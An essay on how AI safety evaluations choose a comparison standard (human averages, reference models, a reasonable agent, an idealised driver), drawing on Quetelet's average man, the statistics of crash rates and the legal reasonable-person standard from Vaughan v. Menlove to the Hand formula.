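# Quetelet's average man, the reasonable person, and the choice of yardstick in AI safety evaluation

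## The inference from "no worse than average" to "safe enough"

In AI safety evaluation, a yardstick is what an evaluator compares a system's safety result with to judge whether the system is safe enough. A result such as three crashes per million miles, or harmful answers to 2% of test questions, is not enough to decide this on its own. Evaluators usually compare it with what typical people or typical models do. The Belgian statistician Adolphe Quetelet had already made the average a standard in the nineteenth century, when he turned it into a human ideal. In the common law, however, the standard of care, the reasonable person, remained separate from what most people do.

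In a hypothetical group of ten drivers, eight have 1 crash per million miles and two have 16. If each drives a million miles, the group has 40 crashes, 32 of them from two people, and the average is 4. A self-driving system with 3 crashes per million miles would have a crash rate a quarter below the average, but three times that of most of the drivers.

"Average" here means the mean, which is the sum of the ten rates divided by ten. The median is the middle rate when the drivers are ranked from safest to least safe (with ten drivers, halfway between the fifth and the sixth). The median is 1, so the system's crash rate is lower than the mean but higher than the median. The distribution is the number of drivers at each rate, and it shows something the mean and median don't, which is that nobody in the group has 4 crashes per million miles. For a trait with a roughly symmetrical distribution,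 like height, the mean and median are nearly the same, and it seldom matters which one people have in mind. But crash rates have a long tail on the bad side, and a few very high values raise the mean without changing the median.

Real crash records have this lopsided shape too. Most drivers can be safer than the average driver, although critics have long ridiculed surveys in which a large majority say they are, on the ground that this is impossible. Elvik's *Can it be true that most drivers are safer than the average driver?* (2013) gives examples of data sets in which about 70% to 90% of drivers were safer than the mean. Luck could explain some of this, since such records often cover only one to three years and most drivers have no crash in that time. Elvik therefore used the mean and variance of the crash counts to estimate how many crashes each group of drivers should expect in the long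 run, and the large majority were still safer than average.

A National Academies appendix on commercial drivers describes a more direct test of whether differences between drivers are due to luck. Researchers filmed 80 drivers in their cabs over a week of normal work and counted episodes of drowsiness. The mean was 6.7 per driver, but 29 drivers had none, and 11 drivers (14%) had 54% of all the episodes. Those 11 averaged about 26 each, compared with fewer than 4 for the other drivers. If all the drivers had been equally prone to drowsiness, the probability of such an uneven pattern would have been below one in 100,000. The safety charity RoSPA, responding to a British government call for evidence on self-driving vehicles, said that human performance varies with experience, impairment and conditions, so a comparison with human drivers in the aggregate can hide differences that matter.

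### What a safety evaluation measures

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines evaluations as systematic assessments of a system's performance, capabilities, vulnerability or potential impacts, and safety as the property of being unlikely to cause harm. A safety evaluation therefore gathers evidence about how likely a system is to cause harm and, ideally, how bad that harm would be. Much of this work uses benchmarks, which are standardised tests on a fixed set of tasks. A common result is a violation rate, the share of a system's responses that break the benchmark's rules.

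In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and described them as normative, whereas traditional benchmarks are descriptive. In their example, OpenAI's GPT-5 outperforms the much older GPT-2 in coherence and knowledge, but an evaluator may judge it less safe because it can produce harmful material, such as weapon designs, that GPT-2 cannot.

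That example concerns capability, which is what a system is able to do. Propensity is what it tends to do when it has the choice. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) draws the distinction in nearly those words and supplies tests for 28 propensities, including risk aversion, altruism and need for power. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that is very good at assigning staff to tasks but has a bias about age or gender. The system can find the best allocation but regularly fails to because of its bias, and more skill would not fix this.

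Evaluators could in principle study either property by examining a model's internal workings or by watching what it does. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) sets out all four combinations of property and method and argues that practically all useful assessments are currently behavioural. This matters for the choice of yardstick because evaluators can also observe people's behaviour, so they compare people and machines on that basis.

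The mathematics of the two properties differs in a way that bears on any comparison with an average. In the standard model of test-taking, the probability that a system with capability $\theta$ succeeds on a task of difficulty $b$ is

$$P = \sigma(a(\theta - b)),$$

where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve rising from 0 to 1 and $a$ sets how steep the rise is. More capability always helps. For propensities, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues multiply two such curves, one rising and one falling:

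$$P = A\,\sigma(a(\theta - b_l))\,\sigma(a(b_u - \theta)).$$

Here $\theta$ is the strength of the tendency, $b_l$ and $b_u$ are the lower and upper limits of the band that suits the task, and $A$ scales the peak to 1. The probability of success is high inside the band and falls on both sides. Suppose a system must choose between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The expected values are $10, $15 and $5, so the 50% chance of $30 is best. A reckless system takes the 1% chance of $500, and an over-cautious one takes the certain $10.

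"At least as capable as the average" has a plain meaning, but a system "about as cautious as the average" could be good or bad, because the task sets the limits of acceptable caution and the population's mean may fall outside them. If most models answer questions for which they lack the information, a new model that does so just as often is still not cautious enough.

An evaluator also cannot infer propensity from capability. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests models under pressure in agentic tasks, found that general capability was largely decoupled from safety propensity. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends measuring propensities alongside dangerous capabilities for a similar reason, since capability alone does not show how likely the harm is. It also cautions that, in both kinds of test, the worst behaviour evaluators find is typically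 only a lower bound on the worst the system could do.

### Four yardsticks

Evaluators who use typical people as the yardstick compare a system either with a human baseline, which is the measured performance of a sample of people on the same test, or with records of how people do the same job. For instance, researchers have compared insurance claims against Waymo's self-driving cars with claims against the overall driving population.

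A safety evaluation can use other AI systems as the yardstick, grading a model against the results of one or more reference models. The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for the most advanced general-purpose models allows this in its *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces online. Under certain conditions, a developer may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a "safe reference model", and may then skip steps the Code otherwise calls for, including independent external evaluation.

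The reasonable agent is a standard of conduct, modelled on the law's reasonable person, and an agent can fall short of it while doing what everybody does. The same Code uses a standard of this kind in its list of dangerous propensities, where "lawlessness" describes a model that acts without reasonable regard to the legal duties that a person in a similar situation would have. That definition does not depend on how often people in that situation break the law. Britain's standard for self-driving vehicles, the careful and competent driver, is another example.

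An idealised reference is a modelled agent that lacks ordinary human or machine failings and may not match any real agent. The British government's consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (2026) reports that one operator compares its driving model with an "ideal human driver" who never gets distracted or tired.

Typical people and other models are statistical norms, which describe what is usual in a population. The reasonable agent is a normative standard, which describes how people ought to act, whether or not most of them do. An idealised reference is harder to classify, because someone has to decide which failings to remove and which to leave in.

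### The two hidden premises

This inference concludes that a system is safe enough because it does no worse than a typical member of some group, such as drivers, doctors, programmers or the models already on the market. Getting from that comparison to a verdict on safety requires two premises that people who make the inference seldom state.

One premise, which I will call the acceptability premise, is that the typical conduct of X is acceptable. In the example of the ten drivers, two people whom most of us would want off the road raise the mean to 4. The British consultation paper notes that "average drivers" in the real population include people who are impaired, distracted or intoxicated. Conduct that the law already forbids therefore helps to set the number that a system has to beat. Switching to the median removes the effect of the two dangerous drivers and, in this example, gives a much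 stricter yardstick, but the inference still needs the premise. If six of the ten drivers read messages at the wheel, the median driver is one of them, and someone still has to judge whether that is good enough.

The other premise, the replacement premise, is that replacing X with S leaves everything else unchanged, including the number of acts, the independence of errors and the kinds of error.

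Even if the system's rate stays at 3 crashes per million miles, the total number of crashes depends on how many miles people travel and whose driving the system replaces. If it takes over all ten million miles, crashes fall from 40 to 30. But if cheap and convenient rides lead people to travel more, the gain shrinks, and beyond about 13.3 million miles there are more crashes than before, even though the system is still better than average per mile. If only the eight careful drivers switch, their crashes rise from 8 to 24, the two dangerous drivers still have 32, and the total rises from 40 to 56. If only the two dangerous drivers switch, the total falls to 14.

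Yu and colleagues describe a related effect with chatbots. They estimate exposure by multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how often such requests occur in real conversations. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, had similar refusal rates for self-harm (97.8%) and for hate and toxicity (95.1%), but the estimated exposure was about 1 in 100,000 queries for self-harm and about 7 in 100,000 for hate and toxicity. These estimates are rough, and we can infer little from them about the harm that follows, but they show that a refusal rate is a poor guide to exposure unless we also know how common the requests are.

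Independence of errors matters most where one agent checks another. If two human reviewers each miss one dangerous mistake in ten, and their errors are independent, both will miss the same mistake about one time in a hundred. If they are replaced by two copies of a system that also misses one in ten, and both copies fail on the same cases, the pair will miss one in ten. Together the copies miss ten times as many mistakes as the two reviewers did, even though each copy is as good as the person it replaced.

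An automated system and a person can have the same error rate but cause different amounts of harm, because their errors can differ in kind. According to the consultation paper, automated vehicles will sometimes drive in ways that look and feel different from human driving, and this may bring different risks in mixed traffic, even though the vehicles never get tired or drunk. Many evaluations would not detect a difference in harm. Of the 210 benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 79% use pass-or-fail proportions as their main or only measure, and only 36 distinguish levels of severity.

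The European Code seems to reflect both premises. A safe reference model must either have passed a full risk assessment or have been on the market before the Code's publication, and in both cases there must be no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. This is a version of the acceptability premise that makes an allowance for models already in use. The new model must raise no materially different risk scenario, score no higher on the relevant capability benchmarks apart from minor and harmless gains, and have no known difference in capabilities, propensities or safeguards that would materially increase the risk. These conditions largely serve the purpose of the replacement premise.

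The law of negligence and the dispute over Quetelet's average man bear mainly on the acceptability premise, because both compare people with other people. One more driver on the road adds only one person's driving, and that driver's lapses are mostly familiar and independent of other drivers' lapses. The AI cases bear on both premises, because an AI system can act millions of times, repeat the same mistake in every copy and fail where no person would.

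## Quetelet's average man

The average man, or *l'homme moyen*, is a fictional person who has the mean value of every trait in a population. These traits included height, weight, strength and a tendency to commit crimes. Quetelet (1796–1874) was an astronomer who founded the Brussels Observatory, and he hoped to find laws of human life as regular as those of the planets. In *A Treatise on Man and the Development of His Faculties* (1835, English edition 1842), he put the average man at the centre of a new science he called social physics.

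Quetelet got from the average to an ideal in three steps. He calculated the mean of a trait, then treated that mean as the population's type, meaning a pattern that its members copy with small errors. Finally, he treated the type as an ideal of health, beauty and goodness. The first step is only arithmetic. The acceptability premise, that typical conduct is acceptable, needs something like the second and third.

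### The law of error

The second step came from astronomy. When several astronomers measure the position of one star, they get slightly different answers. The star has only one position, so the differences must come from the measuring, for instance from haze or an unsteady hand. If $V$ is the true value and $e_i$ is the error in measurement number $i$, the measurement is

$$y_i = V + e_i,$$

and the mean of $n$ measurements is $V$ plus the mean of the errors. If errors are as likely to be too high as too low, they mostly cancel, and the mean is usually closer to $V$ than a single measurement is. For independent errors with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ (a measure of their typical size), the standard deviation of the mean is $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. A hundred measurements are therefore ten times as precise as one.

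Averaging observations was controversial at first. Armatte (2010), in *Statut de la Dispersion*, a history of how statisticians have understood variation, recounts that the English mathematician Thomas Simpson calculated the benefit in 1755. In one of Simpson's examples, the probability of an error of no more than two units rose from 0.667 for a single observation to 0.967 for the mean of six. Thomas Bayes objected that same year that using a bad instrument more often could not remove its error. Bayes was right about errors that are the same in every measurement. If a ruler is two millimetres too short, the mean of several measurements has the same error as each one.

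The law of error describes how individual measurements spread around the true value. Small errors are more common than large ones, and a graph of them has the symmetrical bell shape now called the normal curve. The same shape appears when many small, independent causes add up. In *Hereditary Genius* (1869), the English scientist Francis Galton used a table that Quetelet had calculated for imaginary draws of 999 balls from an urn with enormous and equal numbers of black and white ones. The most likely results are 499 or 500 white balls, and about two-thirds of the time the number of white balls would be between 484 and 515.

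### From one statue to 5,738 soldiers

Quetelet's clearest account of how he moved from astronomy to the study of people is in a book of letters to the Duke of Saxe-Coburg and Gotha (1846). The twentieth letter, which Armatte quotes at length, begins with someone measuring the chest of a gladiator statue a thousand times. The measurements would form a bell curve around the true circumference, and half of them might be within 1 millimetre of it. Quetelet called this distance, which half of the errors exceed, the probable error.

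Quetelet then replaced the statue with a living person, whose breathing would widen the curve without changing its shape. Next he imagined a thousand sculptors copying the gladiator, which would add the copyists' mistakes to the errors of measurement. He wrote that this experiment had in effect already been done, with living men as the copies, though he expected the duke to smile at the idea of anyone trying it. His evidence was a table in an Edinburgh medical journal of the chest measurements of 5,738 men from Scottish regiments. The measurements ranged from about 33 to 48 inches, with a mean of a little over 40, and the number of men decreased on both sides of the mean as the law of error predicts. The probable error was about 33 millimetres.

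Quetelet concluded that 5,738 clumsy measurements of one man's chest would look no more regular than the soldiers' measurements. Without labels, the two sets would be hard to tell apart. He saw the soldiers as imperfect copies of one original, whose chest size was the mean.

Quetelet thought a mean revealed a type only if the measurements formed a bell curve. According to *Quetelet, the average man and medical knowledge*, an article on his two main books, he separated true averages from merely arithmetical ones, such as the average height of the houses in a town. House heights depend on builders' tastes and don't form a bell curve, so he saw no constant cause behind them. In a later letter, he also warned against mixing a regiment of very tall cavalrymen with one of much shorter men, because the mixture would have a mean but no type.

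### Why the soldiers are not copies

This test is flawed because a bell curve can appear with or without an original. A soldier's chest size depends on his parents, diet, illnesses and work, and many small causes like these can produce a bell curve, just as the draws from the urn do. Quetelet's own remark about the two unlabelled sets of numbers undermines this test, because if measurements of one man and measurements of many men look the same, their appearance cannot show that the many men share an original.

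In 1885 the economist and statistician Francis Edgeworth distinguished observations from statistics, in a passage that Armatte quotes. Observations, such as repeated measurements of one star, are "different copies of one original", and their mean estimates something real that caused them. Statistics, such as the chest sizes of a regiment, are "different originals affording one generic portrait", and their mean describes a group.

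The spread also differs, with a probable error of 1 millimetre for the statue and 33 for the soldiers. Quetelet treated this as a change of scale, but Armatte thinks the factor of 33 marks a difference in kind. Measurement errors shrink as instruments improve, but the differences between soldiers do not. Astronomers could measure an angle to within about 2 minutes of arc with Tycho Brahe's quadrant around 1570 and to within 2 seconds with Cassini's in 1744, which is 60 times better.

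Measuring more soldiers makes the average more precise but does not reduce the variation among the men. By the square-root rule, the probable error of the mean of 5,738 chest measurements is about 33 millimetres divided by 76, or less than half a millimetre. Quetelet could therefore know the average very precisely, although half of the men differed from it by more than 33 millimetres. In astronomy, that kind of precision is a reason to correct an individual measurement towards the mean, but a soldier's difference from the average is not an error to be corrected.

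Later statisticians found that even the regularity was weaker than Quetelet had supposed. In the 1870s the French actuary Émile Dormoy compared the variation in several social statistics with the variation expected from drawing balls from an urn whose contents never change. Only the proportion of boys among newborn babies varied as little as the urn draws would.

### When an average deserves authority

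Sometimes the members of a group really are all aiming at one target. In 1907 Galton analysed the tickets from a competition at a livestock show in Plymouth, where visitors guessed how much an ox would weigh after slaughter and dressing. The median of the 787 legible guesses was 1,207 pounds, less than 1% above the actual dressed weight of 1,198 pounds. The mean was closer, at 1,197 pounds.

The guesses were observations in Edgeworth's sense because each visitor was trying to estimate the ox's actual weight. If the same visitors had reported how much beef they ate in a week, the median would have described the visitors, but it would not have been an estimate of how much beef a person should eat.

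The same people can supply both kinds of average. Suppose ten doctors look at one X-ray and eight see a fracture. Their majority view is good evidence that the bone is broken, unless they all learned the same mistake, which is Bayes's problem of the bad instrument again. Now suppose these doctors miss 5% of fractures on average. That figure describes the doctors' performance and may be useful to know, but it is not an estimate of an acceptable miss rate, because no doctor who missed a fracture was trying to estimate one. To set an acceptable rate, we would have to ask what a missed fracture does to a patient and what it would take to miss fewer.

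### The average as an ideal

The third step, treating the average man as an ideal, made Quetelet notorious. If we could determine the average man completely, Quetelet wrote, we might consider him "the type of perfection", and everything that differed from his proportions or condition would be "deformity and disease". Anything outside the observed limits would be a monstrosity. *Adolphe Quetelet, Social Physics and the Average Men of Science 1796–1874* (2016) translates the ideal as "a kind of beauty" and reports that contemporary critics derided the idea. Quetelet extended it to character. A person with all the qualities of the average man of the time would represent "everything that is great, good and beautiful", in the translation in *Quetelet, the average man and medical knowledge*. The mathematician Joseph Bertrand replied in 1889 that such a man would have no passions or vices, would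 be neither mad nor wise and neither ignorant nor learned, and would often be half asleep.

Quetelet argued that every quality is good within suitable limits and becomes bad only at the extremes. He compared people to arrows shot at a target: even if no arrow hits the mark, the holes around it show where it is. One critic objected that the standard of health should be the average of healthy people only. Quetelet answered that averaging only the sick would give the same result, because illnesses depart from health in opposite directions. He admitted that this works only if people do not deviate more to one side than the other, as archers would if they all tended to shoot too high, but he saw no proof that people deviate in this way.

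For some traits this is plausible. A pulse can be too fast or too slow, and a healthy pulse is somewhere in between. Crashes are different because nobody can have fewer than zero. In the group of ten drivers from the previous section, the mean is 4 crashes per million miles, and no driver can be as far below it as the two dangerous drivers are above it. Leaving out the eight careful drivers raises the mean to 16.

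Quetelet's own work on crime has the same problem. He studied the *penchant au crime* (propensity to crime), his term for the probability that a person in given circumstances would commit a crime. About 7,000 to 8,000 people came before the French assize courts each year, and the largest group was always aged 21 to 25. The number of murders and the proportions committed with each type of weapon hardly changed from year to year. He wrote that crime kept to its path "with even more constancy than death". His tables counted people the authorities had accused, so they also depended on which crimes the police and courts pursued.

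France had about 32 million inhabitants, so the average French person had roughly one chance in 4,000 of facing such an accusation in a given year. That figure is a mean over many people who committed no serious crime and a few who did, but it is still part of the average man. If the average man is the type of perfection, then someone with no inclination to crime differs from the type, and that difference is a deformity by Quetelet's definition.

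Quetelet did not accept this consequence. When critics accused him of fatalism, he answered that the number of crimes stayed constant because its causes did, and that better laws and education would lower it. He wanted legislators to make those changes. He therefore regarded the average amount of crime as a fault in society, even though the man he held up as a model had that amount among his traits. He must have judged crime by some standard other than the average.

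Quetelet was also more careful about individual patients than the passage on deformity suggests. A doctor who finds a pulse too quick is comparing the patient with someone in a normal state, and Quetelet thought this usually had to be the average man. But he warned that the comparison could cause serious mistakes. He thought it would be better for doctors to see people while they were well, so that they could use each patient's own healthy state as the yardstick.

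### Averages that fit nobody

Antoine-Augustin Cournot, a French mathematician and economist, raised a different objection in 1843. Even if the mean of each trait were ideal, the means might not fit together in one body. He compared this to averaging the sides of many right-angled triangles, which generally does not produce a right-angled triangle.

Two right-angled triangles show this. One has sides of 3, 4 and 5, and the other has sides of 5, 12 and 13, with $3^2 + 4^2 = 5^2$ and $5^2 + 12^2 = 13^2$. Averaging their sides gives a triangle with sides of 4, 8 and 9, which has no right angle because $4^2 + 8^2 = 80$ and $9^2 = 81$. Its area is about 16, whereas the original triangles have areas of 6 and 30, with a mean of 18.

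This happens because the sides of a right-angled triangle are related through their squares, and the square of an average differs from the average of the squares. Whenever the triangles differ in shape, the average longest side is too long for the other two averages. Traits of living things also depend on each other, as an animal's heart has to suit the size of its body. Cournot expected that the average measurements of an animal's organs could easily be incompatible with each other or with life. He concluded that the average man was, as far as anyone could show, impossible.

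How much this matters depends on how different the individuals are. Quetelet found that adults' weight increases roughly with the square of their height, which is the basis of the body mass index, or BMI (weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres). Two men who are 1.60 and 1.80 metres tall, each with a BMI of 22, weigh about 56.3 and 71.3 kilograms. Their mean height is 1.70 metres and their mean weight is 63.8 kilograms. A man of that height with a BMI of 22 would weigh 63.6 kilograms, so the averaged man is too heavy by a negligible 0.2 kilograms.

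The objection is much stronger for conduct, where people often choose between separate options. If half of drivers steer two metres to the left of a rock in the middle of the road and half steer two metres to the right, the average of their paths runs into the rock.

Quetelet answered his critics in *Du système social* (1848), where he wrote that he had direct proof that the average man was not only possible but "necessary". But each of his bell curves described only one trait. Even perfectly regular curves for height and weight do not show that one person could be average in every trait.

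In the mid-twentieth century the French mathematician Maurice Fréchet proposed to repair the idea by choosing a real member of the population instead of assembling a man out of averages. We first decide how to measure the distance between two people, taking all their traits into account. The typical man is then the person whose total distance from everybody else is smallest. If we add a third triangle, with sides of 6, 8 and 10, to the two above and use ordinary geometric distance, the total distances are about 18.6 for the smallest triangle, 16.6 for the 5-12-13 triangle and 12.2 for the new one. The new triangle is therefore the typical one, and it is right-angled because every member of the group is.

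This answers Cournot's objection, but the result depends on the choice of distance. Somebody has to decide how many centimetres of height count as much as a kilogram of weight, and a different choice can lead to a different person. Fréchet's typical man could exist, but he has bad habits, so the acceptability premise still needs its own defence.

The best-known evidence that average people are rare is Daniels (1952), *The "Average Man"?*, which used measurements of 4,063 US Air Force flying personnel from a 1950 survey. Daniels chose ten measurements useful for designing clothes and counted a man as approximately average on a measurement if he was within about 0.3 standard deviations of the mean. For most of the measurements, this range included between a quarter and a third of the men. This definition was generous, since only about 6% were within half a centimetre of the mean height. Daniels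 then went through the measurements in order and at each step kept only the men who were still average.

The last column of the table below, calculated from Daniels's figures, shows how many men would have been left if the ten measurements had been unrelated to each other.

| Measurement | Men still average | Expected if unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Height | 1,055 | 1,055 |
| Chest circumference | 302 | 266 |
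| Sleeve length | 143 | 82 |
| Crotch height | 73 | 22 |
| Torso circumference | 28 | 6 |
| Hip circumference | 12 | 1.6 |
| Neck circumference | 6 | 0.7 |
| Waist circumference | 3 | 0.2 |
| Thigh circumference | 2 | 0.05 |
| Crotch length | 0 | 0.01 |

Body measurements are somewhat correlated, which is why 28 men were left after five steps rather than the 6 expected if the measurements were independent. But the correlations are far too weak to produce a man who is average in everything. Daniels also looked at 100 measurements of one of the two men who lasted until the ninth step, and only 62 were in the middle 40% of the population.

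With a wider range or fewer measurements, some men would have passed all the tests, and Daniels acknowledged that any definition of "approximately average" is arbitrary. The practical lesson does not depend on the exact count. In Daniels's example, a builder who makes a doorway as high as the average man, about 5 feet 9 inches, forces nearly half of the men to stoop. A doorway of 6 feet 1 inch lets 95% of them through upright. The builder needs to know how heights are distributed, but the right height for the door depends on a decision about how many people should be able to walk through upright.

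### Two meanings of "normal"

The word "normal" makes Quetelet's last step easy to miss. It comes from the Latin *norma*, a carpenter's square, and can mean either that something is usual or that it is as it should be. A doctor who calls a test result normal usually means both.

Georges Canguilhem, a French philosopher of medicine, thought that Quetelet had merged these meanings. *Quetelet, the average man and medical knowledge* quotes him as saying that in Quetelet's notion of the average, "statistical frequency and the norm are seen as identical". The sociologist Maurice Halbwachs had made a similar point in 1912. For Quetelet, a trait was normal, in fact and by right, because it was common. The philosopher Ian Hacking later traced how the word "normal" came to describe both how things are and how they ought to be, which lets a speaker move from one to the other without giving a reason.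 Psychologists have since tested whether people's judgements of what is normal also mix the two.

BMI is an example of why medicine has to distinguish what is usual from what is healthy. Doctors commonly treat a value between about 18 and 25 as normal. If everybody in a country gained ten kilograms, the average BMI would rise and a BMI that used to be high would become usual, but the effects of that weight on people's hearts and joints would not change. To decide where the healthy range ends, doctors need evidence about illness and death at each weight, not just a count of how many people weigh that much.

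Quetelet treated the middle of the bell curve as the ideal, but Galton used the same curve and regarded the middle as mediocre. In a 1908 passage that Armatte quotes, Galton wrote that the law of error had served to get rid of errors, whereas he wanted to preserve and study them. He used the curve to rank people by ability and campaigned for eugenics, the selective breeding of human beings, to move the population towards the upper end. Since both men used the same curve, neither can have got his ideal from it.

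## The reasonable person in law

Courts in negligence cases compare the defendant with a reasonable person, an imaginary figure who takes proper care. A defendant who took less care than this figure would have, and harmed somebody as a result, usually has to pay for the damage. In *Blyth v Birmingham Waterworks* (1856), the judge Baron Alderson gave the classic English definition of negligence as failing to do what a reasonable man would do, "guided upon those considerations which ordinarily regulate the conduct of human affairs", or doing what such a man would not do. The word "ordinarily" creates a difficulty. If the reasonable man does what people ordinarily do, a defendant can answer a claim by showing that everybody else does the same, which is the acceptability premise in legal form.

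### The haystack case

In *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), the defendant, Menlove, had built a large haystack near the edge of his land in Shropshire, close to Vaughan's two cottages. Badly stacked hay can ferment and catch fire on its own, and people warned Menlove repeatedly over five weeks about the state of his. He had insured his stock, and when somebody advised him to take the stack down, he said "he would chance it". He made a kind of chimney through the hay, but the stack still burst into flames. The fire spread to his barn and stables and then destroyed the cottages.

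The trial judge told the jury that Menlove had to be as cautious as a prudent man would have been, and the jury found against him. His lawyer asked for a new trial. He argued that the jury should have considered only whether his client had acted honestly and to the best of his own judgement, because Menlove should not be liable for "the misfortune of not possessing the highest order of intelligence". This argument had some legal support. Courts had tried a prudent-man test for people who accepted bills of exchange (written orders to pay that merchants passed from hand to hand) and were going back to a test of honesty. The lawyer could also quote the trial judge, who had said in one of those cases that he never could understand what the prudent-man test meant.

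Chief Justice Tindal replied that people's judgement was "as variable as the length of the foot of each individual", so it could not serve as the basis for a rule. He kept the existing standard, which was the caution that "a man of ordinary prudence would observe". The other three judges agreed, so defendants can be liable even when they have followed their own best judgement.

Menlove's case was an easy one for this rule, since he would probably have lost under his own lawyer's test too. He heard five weeks of warnings and decided to chance it, which doesn't seem like doing his best, and one of the judges thought he had his insurance in mind. But the rule also covers a defendant who honestly cannot see the danger. It replaced the defendant's own judgment with an outside standard but didn't settle what that standard was, because "ordinary" suggests what most people do and "prudence" suggests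 what careful people do.

### Was Quetelet an influence?

The legal figure of the reasonable person probably does not descend from Quetelet's average man. Quetelet's treatise came out in 1835, two years before the haystack case, and some writers loosely translate *l'homme moyen* as "reasonable man", but these facts are weak evidence of descent, and the rest of the evidence is against it.

Tindal took the prudent man from the law of bailment, which covers people who look after other people's goods. He cited *Coggs v Bernard*, a case from 1703, long before Quetelet was born. Quetelet's treatise was not yet available in English when Tindal gave his judgment in 1837. In *The Fictional Protagonist of Modern Liability Law*, van Oort traces the phrase "reasonable man" to Alderson's judgment in 1856. He argues that Alderson probably adapted a Roman definition of fault as failing to foresee what a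 diligent man could have foreseen. The argument rests partly on similar wording, and van Oort accepts that the French civil code is another possible source. He never mentions Quetelet in this history, and neither do the judges in *Vaughan v. Menlove*.

Quetelet also derived his ideal from a calculated average, whereas the English judges set their standard without calculating anything. If statistical thinking did affect the legal standard, it more likely did so later, through writers who explained the standard in terms of averages.

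### What people do and what they should do

In *The Common Law* (1881), the American jurist Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that life in society requires "a certain average of conduct", and that people have to give up some of their peculiarities for the general welfare. He gave the example of a man who is born hasty and awkward and keeps hurting his neighbours. The courts of Heaven may make allowances for him, Holmes wrote, but his accidents trouble his neighbours just as much as if he had been careless, so they require him to meet their standard at his own risk.

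On a statistical reading, the reasonable person does what ordinary people do. This reading has several advantages. Holmes argued that people must be able to know a legal standard in advance, and it is easier to find out how one's neighbours stack hay than to predict how a jury will judge it. A standard based on common conduct also leaves jurors less room for their private opinions. And sometimes conduct is right because it is common. Either side of the road would do, but once a country has settled on one, a careful driver uses it. Gardner accepts this last point in *The Many Faces of the Reasonable Person* (2015), though he rejects the statistical reading in general. He thinks a juror may treat the reasonable person as an ordinary one where people mainly need to coordinate and a social rule already helps them do so well.

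Holmes supports the statistical reading less than his wording suggests. He wrote that the law considers what would be "blameworthy in the average man", by which he meant a man of ordinary intelligence and prudence. The average mainly sets the man's abilities, and we still have to decide which of his acts deserve blame. An act can be blameworthy even if most men of average intelligence do it. Holmes also accepted that lawmakers might set the standard above common practice. One of his examples was a court that hinted at a stricter rule for pistol accidents because more and more people were carrying pistols. On a purely statistical reading, the spread of the habit would instead have made it more acceptable.

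On a normative reading, the reasonable person does what people should do, whether or not most of them do it. Gardner equates "reasonable" with "justified", so a reasonable person's actions and beliefs rest on reasons that no stronger reason defeats. Miller and Perry (2012) conclude in *The Reasonable Person* that only normative definitions are logically acceptable.

One reason to prefer this reading is that a community of careless people would otherwise count as careful enough by definition. The legal scholar Glanville Williams made the related point that courts could not use their influence to improve ordinary standards if those standards settled every case. He wrote this in a 1961 magazine article, which the language-teaching site UEFAP reproduces as *The Law of Negligence*.

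Williams also pointed out that ordinary people are careful most of the time but not always. Suppose every pharmacist in a city checks the label on 999 of every 1,000 bottles. Each pharmacist is exactly average, but if an unchecked bottle poisons a patient, a court will call that omission negligent. The court judges the act that caused the harm, and a good record is no excuse. In Williams's own example, a driver with twenty-five years of safe driving is liable for an injury caused by a momentary lapse. A person with an average error rate can therefore fall short of the legal standard several times a year.

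The two readings can lead to different verdicts. Gardner imagines a juror in a rape trial who has to decide whether a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have believed that the complainant consented. A juror who asks whether the belief was justified has to consider what counts as good grounds for it, but if the juror asks what an average man there would have believed, a common prejudice could be enough for an acquittal.

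English judges have sometimes encouraged the confusion by calling the reasonable person "the man on the Clapham omnibus", after a London bus route. The phrase originally described an ordinary person whose opinion did not count. In a 1903 libel case, a judge used it to explain that a theatre review could be fair even if the ordinary man would think it wrong. Thirty years later, another judge used it to describe the standard of care, and the name has remained in use.

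In *Healthcare at Home Limited v The Common Services Agency* (2014), the UK Supreme Court rejected the use of witnesses to show how a reasonable person would have understood a document. A company that had lost a contract to supply medical services in Scotland complained that the criteria for bids were unclear, and called witnesses to say that they had understood them differently from the winning bidder. The legal test was how a "reasonably well-informed and normally diligent" bidder would have understood the criteria, and the company argued that real bidders were the best evidence of that. Lord Reed disagreed. He compared it to calling passengers from the Clapham omnibus to say what they would have done, and wrote that even if a party could prove its witnesses were reasonable men, their evidence "would be beside the point". Evidence can inform the court about the circumstances, but the court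 has to apply the standard itself.

The normative reading is therefore the better account of what these courts do. Its main weakness is that somebody has to decide what is justified, and Gardner admits that the reasonable person can end up with the prejudices of whoever is deciding. The statistical reading does not remove this problem, because prejudices can be common too. Jaeger (2021) sorts the proposed definitions into empirical ones, ones based on a principle such as economic efficiency, and hybrids of the two. Tobia (2018) defends a hybrid, drawing partly on experiments with ordinary people.

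### The Hand formula

If common conduct does not settle how much care is enough, judges need some other way to decide. The best-known proposal comes from Learned Hand, an American appeals judge, in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose from its moorings. An owner who leaves out a precaution is negligent, on this test, if

$$B < PL,$$

where $B$ is the burden or cost of the precaution, $P$ is the probability of the accident without it, and $L$ is the size of the loss if the accident happens.

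Suppose a $500 precaution would remove a 1% chance of a $100,000 loss. The expected loss is $0.01 \times \$100{,}000 = \$1{,}000$, which is more than $500, so the formula requires the precaution. The formula doesn't depend on how many people take the precaution, so if 900 of 1,000 operators leave it out, most of the trade is negligent. Those 900 operators save $450,000 between them and cause nine accidents on average, with losses of $900,000.

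The formula can also excuse someone who does less than most people. If the precaution costs $1,500, an operator may skip it even if nine in ten operators take it. If a precaution only reduces the risk, the formula counts only the reduction. A $500 device that lowers the probability from 1% to 0.7% prevents an expected loss of $300, so the formula does not require it.

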